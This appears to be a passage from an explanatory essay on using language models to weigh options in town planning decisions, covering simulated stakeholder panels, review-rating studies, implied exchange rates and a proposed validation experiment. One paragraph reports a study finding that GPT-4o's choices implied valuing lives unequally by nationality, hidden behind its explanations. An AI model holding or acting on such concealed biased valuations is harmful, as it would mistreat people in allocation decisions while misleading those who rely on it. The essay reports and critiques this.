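V = (1/R) × the sum, over all R stakeholders, of that stakeholder's weighted total

The panel used this ranking and further discussion to pick a pathway that reaches net-zero emissions with little hydrogen. Its instructions were to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 unless it could justify an exception, so the result isn't independent evidence that stakeholders would favour such a pathway.

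Because all ten stakeholders use the same scores, averaging their totals gives the same result as averaging their weights first. A single stakeholder with the average weights would also produce that result. The individual weights remain in the records, but the ranking doesn't show whether the stakeholders nearly agreed or strongly disagreed.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose three simulated residents use the three sets of weights that rank the town's plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Their average puts C first. If a fourth resident joins who weights everything equally, like the first, A leads C by 65.4 to 64.6. Whoever writes the prompt decides how many simulated residents hold each view, whereas in a real town the actual number limits this kind of adjustment.

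Ross and Ross see this flexibility as an advantage, since analysts can change the panel's membership and see how much the outcome depends on it. They add that the method takes days instead of months and could help regions that can't afford expert panels. They also keep full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how a score arose. But they did not compare the simulated panel with a human one. The transcripts record what one model produces when asked to play both "industry" and "civil society", and real companies and campaigners might want something else.

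A safer role for a model is to summarise opinions that people have actually given. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) uses models that run on one graphics card to rate 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve in Madrid. The models rated each review ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings to rank the restaurants.

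They then repeated the analysis with different samples of the models' answers and of the reviewers. Changing the reviewers altered the winner far more often than changing the answers did. The models' answers produced at most 4.3% as much variance as the choice of reviewers. A town that gets too few responses to its consultation therefore can't compensate by running the model more often.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also found that neither the evidence nor the reviewers' star ratings identified a single best restaurant in either city. Taking a simple average would still have produced one. They recommend reporting every option that could be best, along with the margins between them. They also advise against rounding before the end, because rounding at every stage left at most two different values across all the restaurants.

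### The exchange rates behind a model's choices

A model's choices between plans imply exchange rates between the criteria, even if nobody has asked it for weights. Suppose the town asks a model to choose between saving ten hectares of marsh and saving €1m a year, and keeps raising the sum of money. If the model switches to the money at €4m, its choices imply that a hectare is worth €0.4m a year.

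In their 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o values human lives. They had the model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted values to its choices. The results implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate would be indefensible in a rule for allocating organs or emergency aid, and someone who read only the model's explanations might never notice it.

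The size of such a ratio depends partly on how the analyst calculates it. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and the model's answers show a preference for one country worth 1 unit. If doubling the number of lives also adds 1 unit, one life in the favoured country counts as much as two elsewhere. If doubling adds only 0.3 units, it takes 3.3 doublings to offset the same preference, and one life counts as much as ten. A model whose answers change little with the number of lives can therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates. It would still be unsafe for allocating organs, because insensitivity to numbers is a serious fault there, but it needs a different correction from a model with a strong preference between countries.

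The order of the options can also change which plan comes out ahead. Suppose the model's answers switch to giving up the ten hectares at €6m when the marsh comes first in the question, but at €2m when the money comes first. Those answers value a hectare at €0.6m and €0.2m a year. With the town's equal-weight prices for outages and cover, A beats B only if a hectare is worth more than about €0.34m a year, so A wins with the marsh first and B wins with the money first. Averaging the two values gives €0.4m, which puts A ahead, even though the two orders favour different plans when used alone.

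An analyst should therefore report the range across orders and wordings as well as the average. Including "equally good" as an answer would show whether a forced choice had turned indifference into a preference. The analyst should also repeat the test for each new version of the model, because its rates may differ from the old one's. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the ten-to-one figure may not hold for its successors.

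### Cheap answers and missing authority

Analysts can test a model as often as they like, which is a major advantage over a human panel, whose members tire. They can reverse the order of the options, split a criterion or add a dominated plan, then ask again. They can also publish the prompts so that critics can rerun them. A small town that cannot afford a team of analysts might get a usable first draft of its table in a day and spend its money on checking the most important figures.

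But a model's answers can be stable because it keeps giving the same typical view. Suppose a tenth of the town lives in the worst-served district. A model that predicted everyone else's choices perfectly would be right 90% of the time even if it was wrong about every person in that district. Averaging ten of its answers would make the result look more reliable, but it still wouldn't reflect those people's choices.

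Accuracy also doesn't give a model the right to decide. Residents can vote out a council that sacrifices the marsh, and they may accept a loss because they had a say. Correctly predicting their votes doesn't give them that say, just as a reliable opinion poll doesn't replace an election. A model therefore seems most useful before people choose, when it can draft scores for experts to check or find questions on which different weights lead to different plans. It could also apply weights that people have already approved, as the software for donor lungs does.

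### An experiment that could settle the matter

The studies so far compare models with students, answer keys, review sites or formulas. None compares a model's weights with those of people who will live with the decision. A town facing a real decision could make this comparison with 300 residents, including extra people from the districts most at risk. Each resident would choose one plan from each of 20 pairs, then repeat the same choices a month later. Before anyone saw the results, researchers would have several models predict each resident's choices from basic facts such as district, age and income, and would record the predictions.

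The second round shows how much agreement is possible. If residents repeat their own choices 80% of the time, a model that matches them 78% of the time is doing almost as well as possible. The model should also predict their choices better than simple rules do, such as using equal weights or copying the choices of a typical resident in a neighbouring town. The researchers would report results separately for each district, each wording and each version of the model, so that a good average doesn't hide a group whose views the model gets wrong.

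A further test would give some groups of residents a performance table drafted by a model and others a table drafted by analysts, with the same few errors planted in both. If the groups with the model's table caught fewer errors, or moved towards the model's suggested weights even when researchers had set those at random, the draft would be influencing their decision. If they caught as many errors as the other groups and reached decisions they still supported a month later, a town could use models for the first draft with some confidence.
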